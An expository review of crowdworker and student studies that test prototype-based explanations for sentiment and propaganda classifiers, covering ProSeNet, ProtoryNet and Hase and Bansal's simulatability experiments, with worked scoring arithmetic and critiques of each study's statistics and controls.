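# User studies of prototype explanations for propaganda and sentiment classifiers

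## How a prototype classifier explains itself and what a user study can measure

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a few categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a person can't tell from the millions of numbers inside a network why it put a text in a particular category. Prototype classifiers are an attempt to make those decisions easier to understand. During training, the model learns a set of reference points called prototypes (ten in some models, a thousand or more in others), and it classifies a new text by how close the text is to each of them. The explanation consists of training sentences that lie near the prototypes that most affected the classification. For example, when the model classifies a film review as negative, the reader might see five negative reviews from the training data that supposedly resemble it.

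Several research groups have run experiments to find out whether those sentences help people. Many of these experiments used crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for small payments. The experiments measured quite different things. Interpreting their results requires knowing what the classifier computes, how the displayed sentences relate to that computation, and what each kind of test can detect.

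### Two classification tasks

A sentiment classifier predicts whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. The texts are usually short restaurant reviews from Yelp or single sentences from film reviews. The labels can come from the reviewers themselves. For example, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, used Yelp's star ratings and counted three stars or more as positive.

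Sentence-level propaganda detection is the task of deciding whether a sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes propaganda as an attempt to influence people's mindset to advance an agenda. Its examples of techniques include name calling, red herrings (irrelevant distractions) and whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults). The data come from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), whose annotators marked 18 such techniques in news text. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses 21,230 of these sentences, 35.2% of which contain propaganda.

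Almost anyone can tell an angry restaurant review from a happy one, so participants can often guess what an accurate sentiment classifier will output without looking at the explanation. Propaganda is hard for non-experts to recognise, so an explanation could help them more. However, sentences without propaganda have little in common except its absence, so it is not obvious what a prototype for that class should look like.

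### From text to verdict

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design that most later models follow and demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits. Ming and colleagues adapted it to text in ProSeNet, whose arithmetic is the easiest to follow.

The encoder, a neural network, first turns the text $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each prototype $p_j$ is a point in the same space. The model measures the squared distance from $z$ to every prototype and converts it into a similarity $a_j$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the two points coincide:

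$$a_j = \exp\left(-\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2\right)$$

Every prototype also carries a learned weight $w_{cj}$ for each class $c$, which sets how strongly closeness to that prototype counts in favour of that class. The model multiplies similarities by weights and adds up the products to get a score for each class. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j, \qquad P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'})}$$

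The program predicts the class with the highest probability. To explain the prediction, it picks the prototypes with the most influence and looks up a training text close to each.

In an example from Ming and colleagues, the input is the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", and the explanation lists two negative prototypes with their similarities and weights. The third row below is an invented positive prototype, added to provide a competing score. The distances are calculated from the similarities.

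| Displayed example | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.37 | 0.69 | 2.1 (negative) | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.1 (negative) | 0.33 |
| great food and friendly staff (invented) | 1.61 | 0.20 | 2.8 (positive) | 0.56 |

The negative class scores 1.45 + 0.33 = 1.78, with 1.45 coming from a single prototype, and the positive class scores 0.56. The softmax gives the negative class a probability of $e^{1.78}/(e^{1.78}+e^{0.56})$, or about 77%.

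The prototype most similar to a text can have less influence on the verdict than a less similar one, because prototypes have different weights. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that praises good food and kind service. The most similar prototype, at 0.90, has a weight of only 1.21 and adds about 1.1 to the score. Another prototype has a similarity of 0.52 but a weight of 8.07, and adds 4.2. Its displayed text is about a "great hidden gem" and great friends, and mentions neither food nor service. Anyone who sees only the texts would probably pick the wrong prototype as the main reason for the verdict.

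Other models also base the verdict on closeness to a set of learned points, but they compute the score differently. Li and colleagues and Das and colleagues put the distances directly into the weighted sum, so a prototype needs a negative weight for a short distance to raise its class's score. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, count only the most similar prototype of each class, which makes the explanation shorter. *Learning to Explain* (2025) compares directions in the space (cosine similarity) rather than distances.

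### An exact link and an approximate one

An explanation of this kind rests on two links, and they are not equally strong.

Anyone with the similarities and the weights can redo the sum and get the model's exact output. The prototypes account for the whole prediction only if nothing else enters the sum, so Das and colleagues fixed the constant term of their final layer at zero. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same additive arithmetic for models that generate text, but keeps a remainder that the prototypes do not account for. The sum is still exact, but the remainder can't be traced to training text.

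The exact arithmetic also covers only the steps after the encoder, so it shows that a review is close to a prototype but not why the encoder placed it there. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) acknowledge in *Proto-lm* that their model's interpretability is limited by that of the underlying language model.

The example shown to the reader generally only approximates the prototype. A prototype is a list of numbers, and no procedure reliably turns such a list back into a sentence, so the reader sees the training text whose own list of numbers is closest. Training narrows this gap but does not necessarily close it. Li and colleagues added one penalty that pulls every prototype towards at least one training example and another that pulls every training example towards some prototype. Xie and colleagues measured the remaining distance and found it about as small in their own model as in ProtoTEx,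 the model of Das and colleagues, and much larger when they trained prototypes with an older objective from image recognition.

Moving each prototype onto its nearest training text removes the gap between them. Ming and colleagues do this every four passes through the training data. *This Looks Like That* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, proves that if the move is small enough, it doesn't change the classification of images that the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. With text, the move is not always small. Friedrich and colleagues compared models with and without it. In the version built on the text encoder of CLIP (a model trained on images and captions), accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.2% on Yelp reviews and from 73.6% to 63.5% on film reviews, even though they readjusted the final weights after the move. This suggests that the nearest training sentences were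 not good substitutes for the prototypes.

A designer can either leave the prototypes where training put them and display sentences that only roughly represent them, or make the sentences match the prototypes exactly and perhaps lose some accuracy. Even with an exact match, the reader still has to guess why the input was close to the prototype, because a sentence has many properties (its topic, tone, length, an exclamation mark) and the display does not show which of them mattered.

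### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most of the later discussion depends on this distinction.

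An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and attaches similar ones to a classifier's outputs. These explanations will read well, but they need not reflect what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge takes one for the real reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

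Researchers usually argue that a prototype classifier's explanations are faithful because of its architecture. Das and colleagues, for example, call their explanations faithful by design because the prototypes feed directly into the prediction. This is a good argument about the link between prototypes and prediction, but it does not establish how well the displayed sentences represent the prototypes. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to test models with built-in explanations by the same standards as all others.

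### What participants do and what the answers can show

In a matching test, participants read a text and pick the most similar of several displayed examples. This shows whether closeness in the encoder's space agrees with the similarity people see. The two may not agree, and *ProtoSSL* (2026), a study of prototypes for heart recordings, argues that researchers must measure the agreement separately for each model. The seven medical students in that study judged only cases that the model had classified correctly, so their answers don't show how the explanations look when the model is wrong. Matching tests also leave out the weights. In the hidden-gem case above, a participant who matched perfectly would have chosen a prototype that contributed about a quarter as much as the leading one. In a preference test, participants choose the better of two explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in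 *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this binary forced choice and regard it as a basic check of face validity.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants typically answer on a Likert scale, a set of ordered options such as 1 to 7, or "definitely" to "definitely not". Ratings of how good an explanation seems directly measure its plausibility. Ratings of trust need more careful interpretation, because trust is only desirable when the model's verdict is right. An explanation that raises trust in right and wrong verdicts alike leads to over-reliance, where people accept the model's mistakes.

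In an error-detection test, participants have to say whether the classifier's prediction is wrong, or which part of an explanation does not belong. Success would show that the explanation contains usable warning signs. However, the experimenter has to include enough errors. ProSeNet classifies 95.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, so a random sample of twenty would contain about one mistake.

Another approach is to give participants the classifier's task, such as deciding whether a sentence contains propaganda, with the explanation as an aid. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments in which real users carry out a real task from those in which lay people do a simplified version, and studies where crowdworkers judge isolated sentences are of the second kind. Better answers show that the displayed examples are useful, but not that the model relied on them, since five well-chosen propaganda sentences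 might teach a reader something even if the classifier never used them. A random-example control, in which some participants see randomly chosen training texts instead, tests whether the selection matters. The benefit also depends on the classifier's accuracy, because examples that support a wrong verdict steer participants towards the wrong answer.

The remaining tests measure how well people can predict the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In forward prediction, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, participants get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual version, participants get the input, the output and the explanation, and say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal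 instead show participants an edited input and ask them to predict the new output, which is easier to score than free-form edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines the test this way.

Prediction tests come closest to measuring whether a person has understood the model, but participants can do well on them without understanding it. One way is to give the true answer. Someone who reads every Yelp review correctly and ignores the explanation will agree with ProSeNet 95.5% of the time, so a careful experimenter includes equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions. The other way is through label leakage. If all five displayed examples carry the label "positive", the participant can score well by copying the label. Researchers disagree about whether even a result free of these problems is evidence of faithfulness. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating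 Explanations* (2024) argues that it can be, with caveats, while Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement measures plausibility instead.

All these measures come from samples, often small ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. If participants get 30 of 50 independent answers right, the score is 60% and the interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. The interval is wider if some answers come from the same person, because they carry less information than the same number from different people. Between two groups with 50 answers each, a difference of ten percentage points could easily arise by chance.

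## ProSeNet and ProtoryNet: matching restaurant reviews to prototypes and finding the faulty one

ProSeNet's examples can only help readers who see how they resemble the review. Ming and colleagues tested whether people see the resemblance, using crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who were not experts in machine learning. They thought that asking people directly whether an explanation was interpretable would produce very subjective answers, so they used a multiple-choice matching test instead. The developers of a later model, ProtoryNet, reused the format to compare their model with ProSeNet and added a task in which participants had to find the prototype behind a wrong prediction.

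### The ProSeNet matching test

In each question, participants read a Yelp review of fewer than 25 words and chose which of three prototype sentences expressed the most similar sentiment, or "None of the above". One of the three was the prototype closest to the review in the encoder's space. The researchers picked the other two at random from the rest of the model's 80 effective prototypes (those with more than a negligible weight).

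In the published sample question, the review raves about the food and service and recommends the mushrooms with the steak. The three prototype sentences are also raves. One calls the sangria a must-try, another mentions a delightful owner, and the third is about chocolate and raspberry flavours. A reader might well pick the sangria sentence because it also recommends something specific. However, ProSeNet shortens each prototype to its key words, which the question prints in capitals, and it keeps only "try" from the remark about the sangria. Participants could therefore match two texts for a reason that played almost no part in the model's comparison.

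The study had 70 questions, split into four questionnaires of 17 or 18. Twenty people answered each questionnaire, which also included three quality checks, such as a repeated question with its options reordered. Ming and colleagues threw out responses that failed more than one check, which left an average of 12.5 valid answers per question, or about 50 of the 80 responses.

There is no independent answer to which sentence is most similar, so the researchers treated the option with the most votes as correct. ProSeNet's closest prototype was the most popular option on 61.8% of questions. Participants chose the most popular option 66.7% of the time on average, so the model matched the group's choice almost as often as a typical participant did. A third of individual answers differed from that choice, so many questions had no obvious answer.

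The figure for people is probably too high, because each participant's own vote helped decide the "correct" answer and the researchers removed anyone who agreed with the majority less than half the time. This rule removes people who click at random, but also some careful ones. Someone whose long-run agreement rate was 60% would fall below half on 17 or 18 questions about one time in six by chance. The model's real disadvantage may therefore be smaller than 4.9 percentage points.

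The 61.8% also favours the model because it leaves out questions on which "None of the above" won, where people saw no good match. Ming and colleagues give a figure of 13.1% for this option. If that is the share of questions it won, about 61 questions remained, and counting the excluded ones as failures would lower the model's score to about 54%.

The random options also made many questions easy. Suppose that half the prototypes are positive and that participants notice only whether a sentence is positive or negative. In about a quarter of the questions, both random options have the opposite sentiment, so participants always pick the model's choice. In half the questions, one random option has the same sentiment, and they pick the model's choice half the time. In the last quarter, all three options have the same sentiment, and they pick it a third of the time. The total is 25% + 25% + 8%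 = 58%, which is not far below the model's 61.8%. Agreement at this level is weak evidence that the model's matches resemble people's in anything beyond sentiment. A stricter test would have used only options with the same sentiment as the review.

### Revising the prototypes

Ming and colleagues then used the answers to improve the model. Whenever the majority rejected the model's choice, they looked at that prototype and the reviews closest to it. If those reviews had mixed sentiments, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed in sentiment but the prototype represented them badly, for instance because part of it was misleading, they replaced it with one of those reviews. They changed 13 prototypes and removed 5, almost a quarter of the 80.

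The crowdworkers' votes showed only which prototypes needed attention. The researchers repaired them using their own judgement of what counted as consistent sentiment. They then trained the model further with the chosen sentences fixed as its prototypes, so the encoder had to adjust to them. This made the new sentences part of the model's computation, not just its displayed explanations. Accuracy on the test set rose by only 0.1 percentage points, so a classifier can perform about equally well with prototypes that people find more or less convincing.

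In a second round on Mechanical Turk, with about 12.3 valid answers per question, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 61.8% to 68.2%. Ming and colleagues say that it increased "significantly", but they don't report a statistical test. A rough check is possible with the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. With 61 questions in each round, the standard error of the difference is

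$$\sqrt{\frac{0.618 \times 0.382}{61} + \frac{0.682 \times 0.318}{61}} \approx 0.086$$

or 8.6 percentage points. This is larger than the rise itself, which was 6.4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 23. Using all 70 questions hardly changes this.

That calculation assumes that the second round used new reviews. If it used the same ones, comparing the results for each question across rounds would be more precise, but 6.4 points is only four or five questions. Even if all of them changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a fair coin would produce such a one-sided result 6% to 13% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Reusing the reviews would also mean that the researchers tested their repairs on the same cases that had guided those repairs.

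Two other results make the improvement less clear. The share of "None of the above" answers stayed at 13.1%, although better prototypes should have made people choose it less often. The participants' own agreement with the majority also rose, from 66.7% to 69.8%, which could mean the second set of questions was slightly easier. The repair may well have helped, but the study was too small to establish that.

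### How ProtoryNet reads a review

A long review often contains both praise and complaints, and it can be hard to find one training review that resembles all of it. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, addressed this by matching each sentence separately. Their model, ProtoryNet, encodes sentence number $t$ as a point $e_t$ and measures its distance $d$ to every prototype $p_k$. It turns the distance into a similarity much as ProSeNet does, with a constant $\psi$ that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance:

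$$s_{t,k} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(e_t, p_k)}{\psi^2}\right)$$

For each sentence, ProtoryNet keeps only the largest similarity to a prototype and sets the rest to zero. It then feeds the results, in order, into a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time while retaining information about earlier items. The network's final state determines the prediction. ProSeNet also uses a recurrent network, but as its encoder, so it processes the whole review before comparing it with any prototype.

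The table below shows how a version of ProtoryNet with only 15 prototypes matched one negative review. The sentiment scores run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Hong and colleagues obtained them by separately running each prototype through the finished model.

| Sentence in the review | Matched prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| I used to LOVE this place | I love this place | 0.972 |
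| But the service was TERRIBLE | Food was terrible | 0.011 |
| The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food | They finally brought my food out… | 0.027 |
| I won't be coming back | I won't be going back | 0.011 |

The reader can see the sentiment drop after the first sentence, and Hong and colleagues call the sentiment's path through the review a prototype trajectory. The matches are only approximate. The first prototype expresses a present affection instead of a past one, and the second is about the food instead of the service.

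The last step is harder to follow than in ProSeNet, where a reader can redo the weighted sum. The recurrent network doesn't use the sentiment scores directly, and its prediction depends on the order of the sentences. When Hong and colleagues replaced the network with a simple average of the scores, accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 96.2% to 80.2%. A reader who averages the displayed scores to judge a review would therefore often disagree with ProtoryNet's prediction.

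### The ProtoryNet survey

The 2020 version reported a survey of 58 people, and a later version reported 111, of whom 42 described themselves as non-technical. The non-technical participants came from Mechanical Turk. The technical ones came from the researchers' own institution, held at least a master's degree and had advanced knowledge of recurrent networks. The number of technical participants tripled between the two versions, from 23 to 69. If the researchers added new responses to the old ones after seeing the first results, their significance tests would overstate the evidence.

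Some of the technical participants may also have known the researchers or guessed which model the researchers had developed. This matters most for subjective ratings, but it could also affect how much effort they put into the other tasks.

The matching test had ten questions for ProtoryNet and ten for ProSeNet, all from Yelp reviews. As in the earlier study, the options were the model's own match, two random prototypes and "None of the above". This time the model's match counted as the right answer, regardless of what most participants chose. Hong and colleagues found that both technical and non-technical participants agreed with ProtoryNet more often than with ProSeNet, and the difference was statistically significant in each group. They found no significant difference between the two groups, but a survey of this size could easily miss a moderate one, so the result is too weak to support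 their conclusion that both groups understood the prototypes equally well.

The small number of questions is a bigger problem. A significance test that compares participants' scores shows whether other people would probably answer the same twenty questions similarly, but not whether the result would hold for other reviews. Suppose that 60% of each model's matches look right to everyone and the rest look right to nobody. With ten questions per model, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, no matter how many people took part.

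Participants also rated how easy it was to choose a prototype, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). They generally found ProtoryNet easier, and the advantage was more significant for the technical group. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), a paper on image models, cautions that rating scales can be unreliable when people don't agree on what each option means. A recurrent-network specialist and a crowdworker may well have different ideas of "difficult", which makes comparisons between the two groups especially doubtful.

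Hong and colleagues attribute ProtoryNet's advantage to its sentence-level prototypes, because two sentences are easier to compare than two whole reviews. This is plausible, but the effect of length is hard to separate from the models' other differences. Ming and colleagues had built and tested ProSeNet on reviews of fewer than 25 words, and only about 9% of the Yelp reviews in the 2020 comparison were that short. The comparison reflects the reviews people actually write, but a test on short reviews would show whether ProtoryNet has any advantage besides giving people shorter texts to compare.

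A second survey tested whole trajectories by asking participants to read a review and choose which of four sequences of prototypes matched it. The researchers kept 37 people after removing incomplete answers and anyone who spent less than a minute on the four questions. Some saw sequences from a model with 15 prototypes and others from a model with 100, because prototypes in a smaller set are easier to tell apart but provide fewer close matches. The average score was around 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the paper also uses these four reviews to illustrate the method, so they may be clearer than most.

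### Similarity and the verdict

Matching tests leave out the weights, so even a high score does not show how ProSeNet turns similarities into a classification. Swapping the weights of its two classes would make the model classify rave reviews as negative and complaints as positive, but its matching score would stay the same.

The two models also use different encoders, so ProtoryNet's better score may come largely from its general-purpose encoder rather than from sentence-level prototypes or trajectories. ProtoryNet starts with a sentence encoder pretrained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. ProSeNet, in its original form, learned its encoder from Yelp ratings, which train it to separate praise from complaints but give it little training in separating praise for the food from praise for the staff. Using the same encoder in both models would have shown how much of the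 difference in scores came from the encoder.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. In 2020 they warned that a prototype is only the closest available example and doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as the sentence it matches. They later added that the similarity score isn't explained, so users may still not understand why the model rates two sentences as similar. In *ProtoryNet*, Hong, Wang and Baek (2023) nevertheless summarise the survey as showing that people find the model more intuitive and easier to understand than "other prototype-based methods", although the survey compared it only with ProSeNet.

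### Naming the faulty prototype

The error-detection task came closer to testing whether people understood how a model reached its prediction. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two models and used a worked example to explain how it makes predictions. Participants then saw three reviews that the model had misclassified. For each, they had to say which displayed prototype had caused the mistake, or answer "I can't decide".

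One sample question uses a three-sentence complaint about a car repair, which begins "Don't go", describes new problems after an $800 bill, and ends "Unbelievable!" Participants learn from the form that the review is negative and that ProtoryNet classified it as positive. ProtoryNet matched the first sentence to a prototype about never going back (sentiment score 0.005), the second to one about complaint letters (0.198), and the third to "but eh" (0.683). The intended answer is almost certainly "but eh", and participants could find it without reading any of the sentences by picking the only score above 0.5, which is a form of label leakage.

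The ProSeNet version of the question uses the same review but displays three much longer prototypes. The worked example showed participants how to multiply each similarity by its weight, add the results and read a total above zero as a positive verdict. All three of its prototypes were positive, so it did not show how to handle a negative one. The natural extension is to subtract the negative prototype's contribution, as in the last column below.

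| Displayed example, in brief | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supermarket with great service, open 24 hours | 0.732 | 0.784 (positive) | +0.57 |
| A tiny Starbucks with fast, friendly staff | 0.718 | 0.445 (negative) | −0.32 |
| A fried-chicken meal that exceeded expectations | 0.715 | 0.751 (negative) | −0.54 |

The total is −0.28, which would suggest a negative prediction, but the form lists the model's prediction as positive. Prototypes missing from the display may have made the difference, but participants had no way of knowing that, so anyone who tried to do the arithmetic could reasonably be confused. The labels offer a shortcut here too, because only the supermarket prototype counts as positive. But the chicken review looks just as wrong, because it is a happy review that counts as evidence for a negative prediction and has nothing to do with cars.

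Participants generally did better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet. The difference was significant for the technical group but not for the non-technical one, and both groups found ProSeNet about equally difficult. Judging by the sample questions, the difference could be due as much to a clearer clue in one form and confusing arithmetic in the other as to the models themselves. Each model also had only three questions, so one confusing question could change the result considerably.

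The researchers chose which prototype was at fault, and report that the participants' consensus later matched their choice. This agreement makes the answer key less arbitrary, but people who follow the same numerical clue will agree whether or not the clue is right. The researchers could have tested their choice by replacing the match for "Unbelievable!" with a negative prototype and rerunning the recurrent network to see whether the prediction changed. The three displayed scores average only about 0.30, so the network must have used their order or similarities in a way the explanation doesn't show, and "but eh" may not be the whole cause.

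The form also told participants that the prediction was wrong. In ordinary use, readers have to notice the mistake themselves, while seeing an explanation that appears to support the prediction. The task therefore did not measure whether prototype explanations reduce over-reliance.

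## Hase and Bansal: predicting a film-review classifier before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal tested whether people could predict a model's output, first without explanations and then with them. This differs from testing whether people can match a review to the right prototype, which they can do without knowing which verdict the classifier will reach. The study compared a prototype classifier's explanations with four other kinds. Prototypes did best when people had to predict how an edit would affect the output, but that result combines film reviews with income data, so it is weaker evidence about sentiment classifiers than a result from film reviews alone would be.

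### Participants and explanations

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involve probabilities. The students attended in person, learned about the task and one explanation method, and took a screening test. Hase and Bansal excluded two students who scored too low and a third who finished suspiciously quickly, which left 29. Ten students took part twice, with a different dataset and method the second time, for a total of 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

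In one task, a model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, a model used tabular data, such as a person's age and occupation, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Five explanation methods and two datasets made ten conditions, each with only a handful of participants. A full test had at most 64 questions, so the 223 responses about prototypes on film reviews may have come from as few as four tests.

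The prototype classifier has a simpler scoring rule than ProSeNet. For film reviews it has 40 prototypes per class, and the score of class $c$ is the input's similarity to the closest prototype in that class's set $P_c$:

$$s_c = \max_{p_j \in P_c} \exp\left(-\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2\right)$$

The model predicts the class with the higher score, which is the class of the nearest prototype. It classified 80.6% of test sentences correctly, compared with 80.9% for the conventional network on which the researchers built it. Each prototype coincides with the point for one training sentence, so the displayed example represents the prototype exactly.

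Participants saw the score of the predicted class, the nearest prototype and up to six important words from the input. To measure a word's importance, the researchers blanked it out and recalculated the similarity to that prototype. They did not show words that made little difference, so some explanations had no important words.

The explanation did not include the closest prototype of the other class. Suppose a review's similarity to its nearest positive prototype is 0.60. A small edit could easily change the classifier's prediction if the review's similarity to its nearest negative prototype is 0.55, but would be much less likely to change it if that similarity is only 0.10. A participant who saw only the positive prototype and its score couldn't tell these cases apart.

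The four other methods explained a conventional network. LIME approximates the network's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum and lists the words with the largest weights. Anchor finds a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely. Decision Boundary changes words one at a time until the prediction flips. Composite combines these three methods with prototypes. Its prototypes came from a separate classifier that shared the network's encoder, so they didn't produce the output that participants had to predict.

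### The forward and counterfactual tests

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the first 16.
3. They returned to the original 16 inputs, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output on the inputs from phase 2 again, still without explanations for those inputs.

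The effect of the explanations is participants' accuracy in phase 4 minus their accuracy in phase 2. To improve, participants had to learn something general about the model from the 16 explanations and remember it.

The counterfactual test had only two rounds. In the first, participants saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label and the model's prediction. They also saw an edited version of each input and predicted the model's output for it. In the second round, they answered the same questions, but with an explanation of the model's prediction for each original input. They could consult the explanation while answering, so they had less to remember.

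A program edited the film reviews by swapping words for others with similar uses, usually no more than five per sentence. For each review, it generated 10,000 candidates and randomly picked one with the required effect on the model's prediction. Half of the chosen edits changed the prediction, and the rest left it the same.

### Four controls

In the forward test, Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. This prevents label leakage, which methods such as LIME would otherwise cause because their explanations include the model's predicted output. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for both purposes. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation of the original input, whose output they already knew.

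The second control was a baseline in which participants first saw the same examples without explanations. This let the researchers estimate how much people could learn from the model's predictions alone.

They also balanced the inputs, with equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative predictions, so a participant who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, a participant who always repeated the model's original prediction would also score 50%.

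Finally, participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, an explanation that covered only a few cases might have looked better than it was, because people would have answered only in those cases.

Balancing did not remove all the benefit of prior knowledge. In the forward tests, participants scored 69.7% before they saw any explanations. Anticipating every correct prediction by the model would account for only 50 points, so they must also have anticipated at least 39% of its mistakes. They may have learned some of this from the 16 examples, but people and models may also make the same mistakes on ambiguous sentences. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence for this when they used language models in place of human participants. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models scored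 above 70% on several balanced datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions.

### Results for the prototype explanations

The table below gives the prototype results. The top two rows and the bottom two rows split the same 415 responses in different ways. "Before" is the estimated average accuracy without explanations, across participants in all five methods.

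| Data | Responses | Before | Change (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | 223 | 62.7% | +3.68 | −6.0 to +13.4 | .421 |
| Income records, both tests | 192 | 70.7% | +1.68 | −8.4 to +11.8 | .711 |
| Forward tests, both datasets | 223 | 69.7% | −2.64 | −12.2 to +7.0 | .566 |
| Counterfactual tests, both datasets | 192 | 63.1% | +9.53 | +1.0 to +18.1 | .032 |

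Only the counterfactual result is statistically significant, and it pools film reviews with income records. Hase and Bansal write that prototypes did reliably well on counterfactual tests in both domains, but they don't report a separate estimate for each, so the gain could have been large on film reviews and small on income records, or the reverse. The only estimate for film reviews alone is the 3.68-point gain across both tests, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore did not show a significant benefit of prototypes for predicting a sentiment classifier.

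The p-value of .032 also needs some context. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two types of test, which makes ten comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{10} \approx 0.28$$

or 28%. A result like this is a good reason to run a larger experiment on prototypes, but it is not strong evidence by itself.

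The forward result could mean that participants learned nothing from the prototypes, or that they learned something and forgot it before they needed it. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people can see them alongside the inputs. This would fit the difference between the two tests, although the intervals are wide and overlap.

### Answering the same questions twice

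Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* because participants always saw the examples without explanations first. By the second round, they had more practice and had already thought about each question once.

The results for the other methods make this objection more serious for the counterfactual test. Accuracy rose with all five methods, from 2.48 points for Decision Boundary to 9.53 for prototypes. The average gain for the other four methods, weighted by the number of responses, was 5.4 points. If that gain came from answering twice, only about 4 of the 9.5 points would be specific to prototypes, and a difference that small would be well within the margin of error. But the other explanations may also have helped, in which case subtracting their gains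 would understate the effect of prototypes. A group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations would have distinguished the two possibilities.

In the forward test, the average change across all five methods was almost exactly zero. This suggests that either practice alone did not help much or the explanations did enough harm to cancel out its benefit.

Hase and Bansal checked for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise by chance on a second attempt. The largest gains came from groups whose initial scores were above the overall average or, in one case, just below it, so unusually low initial scores do not explain the gains.

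Colin and colleagues redesigned the protocol for image classifiers and recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk, each of whom took part in only one condition. The researchers removed the true labels from the learning phase because participants don't need them to learn what the model does and could be biased by them. Another group saw highlights that had nothing to do with the model. These participants did slightly worse overall than people without highlights on two of the three tasks and slightly better on the third, which makes it less likely that explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. However, this test used images, and Hase and Bansal's experiment had no equivalent group that saw random prototypes.

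### Two edited film reviews

In Hase and Bansal's example of a success, the original review is "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The model classified it as positive, which is a mistake on most readings. The edited version is "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Participants had to predict whether the model would also classify this version as positive, and it did.

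The nearest prototype was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." The important words in the input were "but" and "funny". The input and the prototype both criticise a film and then partly take the criticism back. The edit kept that structure and both important words, so a participant could reasonably infer that the edited review would stay close to the prototype and still be classified as positive.

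Three of six participants gave the right answer before seeing explanations, and five of six did afterwards. The example illustrates how a prototype could help, but it cannot establish that a prototype caused the improvement. The six include people who saw LIME explanations, so we can't tell how many prototype users changed their minds. The LIME explanation also contained a useful clue, because it assigned positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit did not change. If six people guessed at random, at least five would be right about 11% of the time.

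In the failure example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change after seeing explanations, and no explanation method improved on its earlier score.

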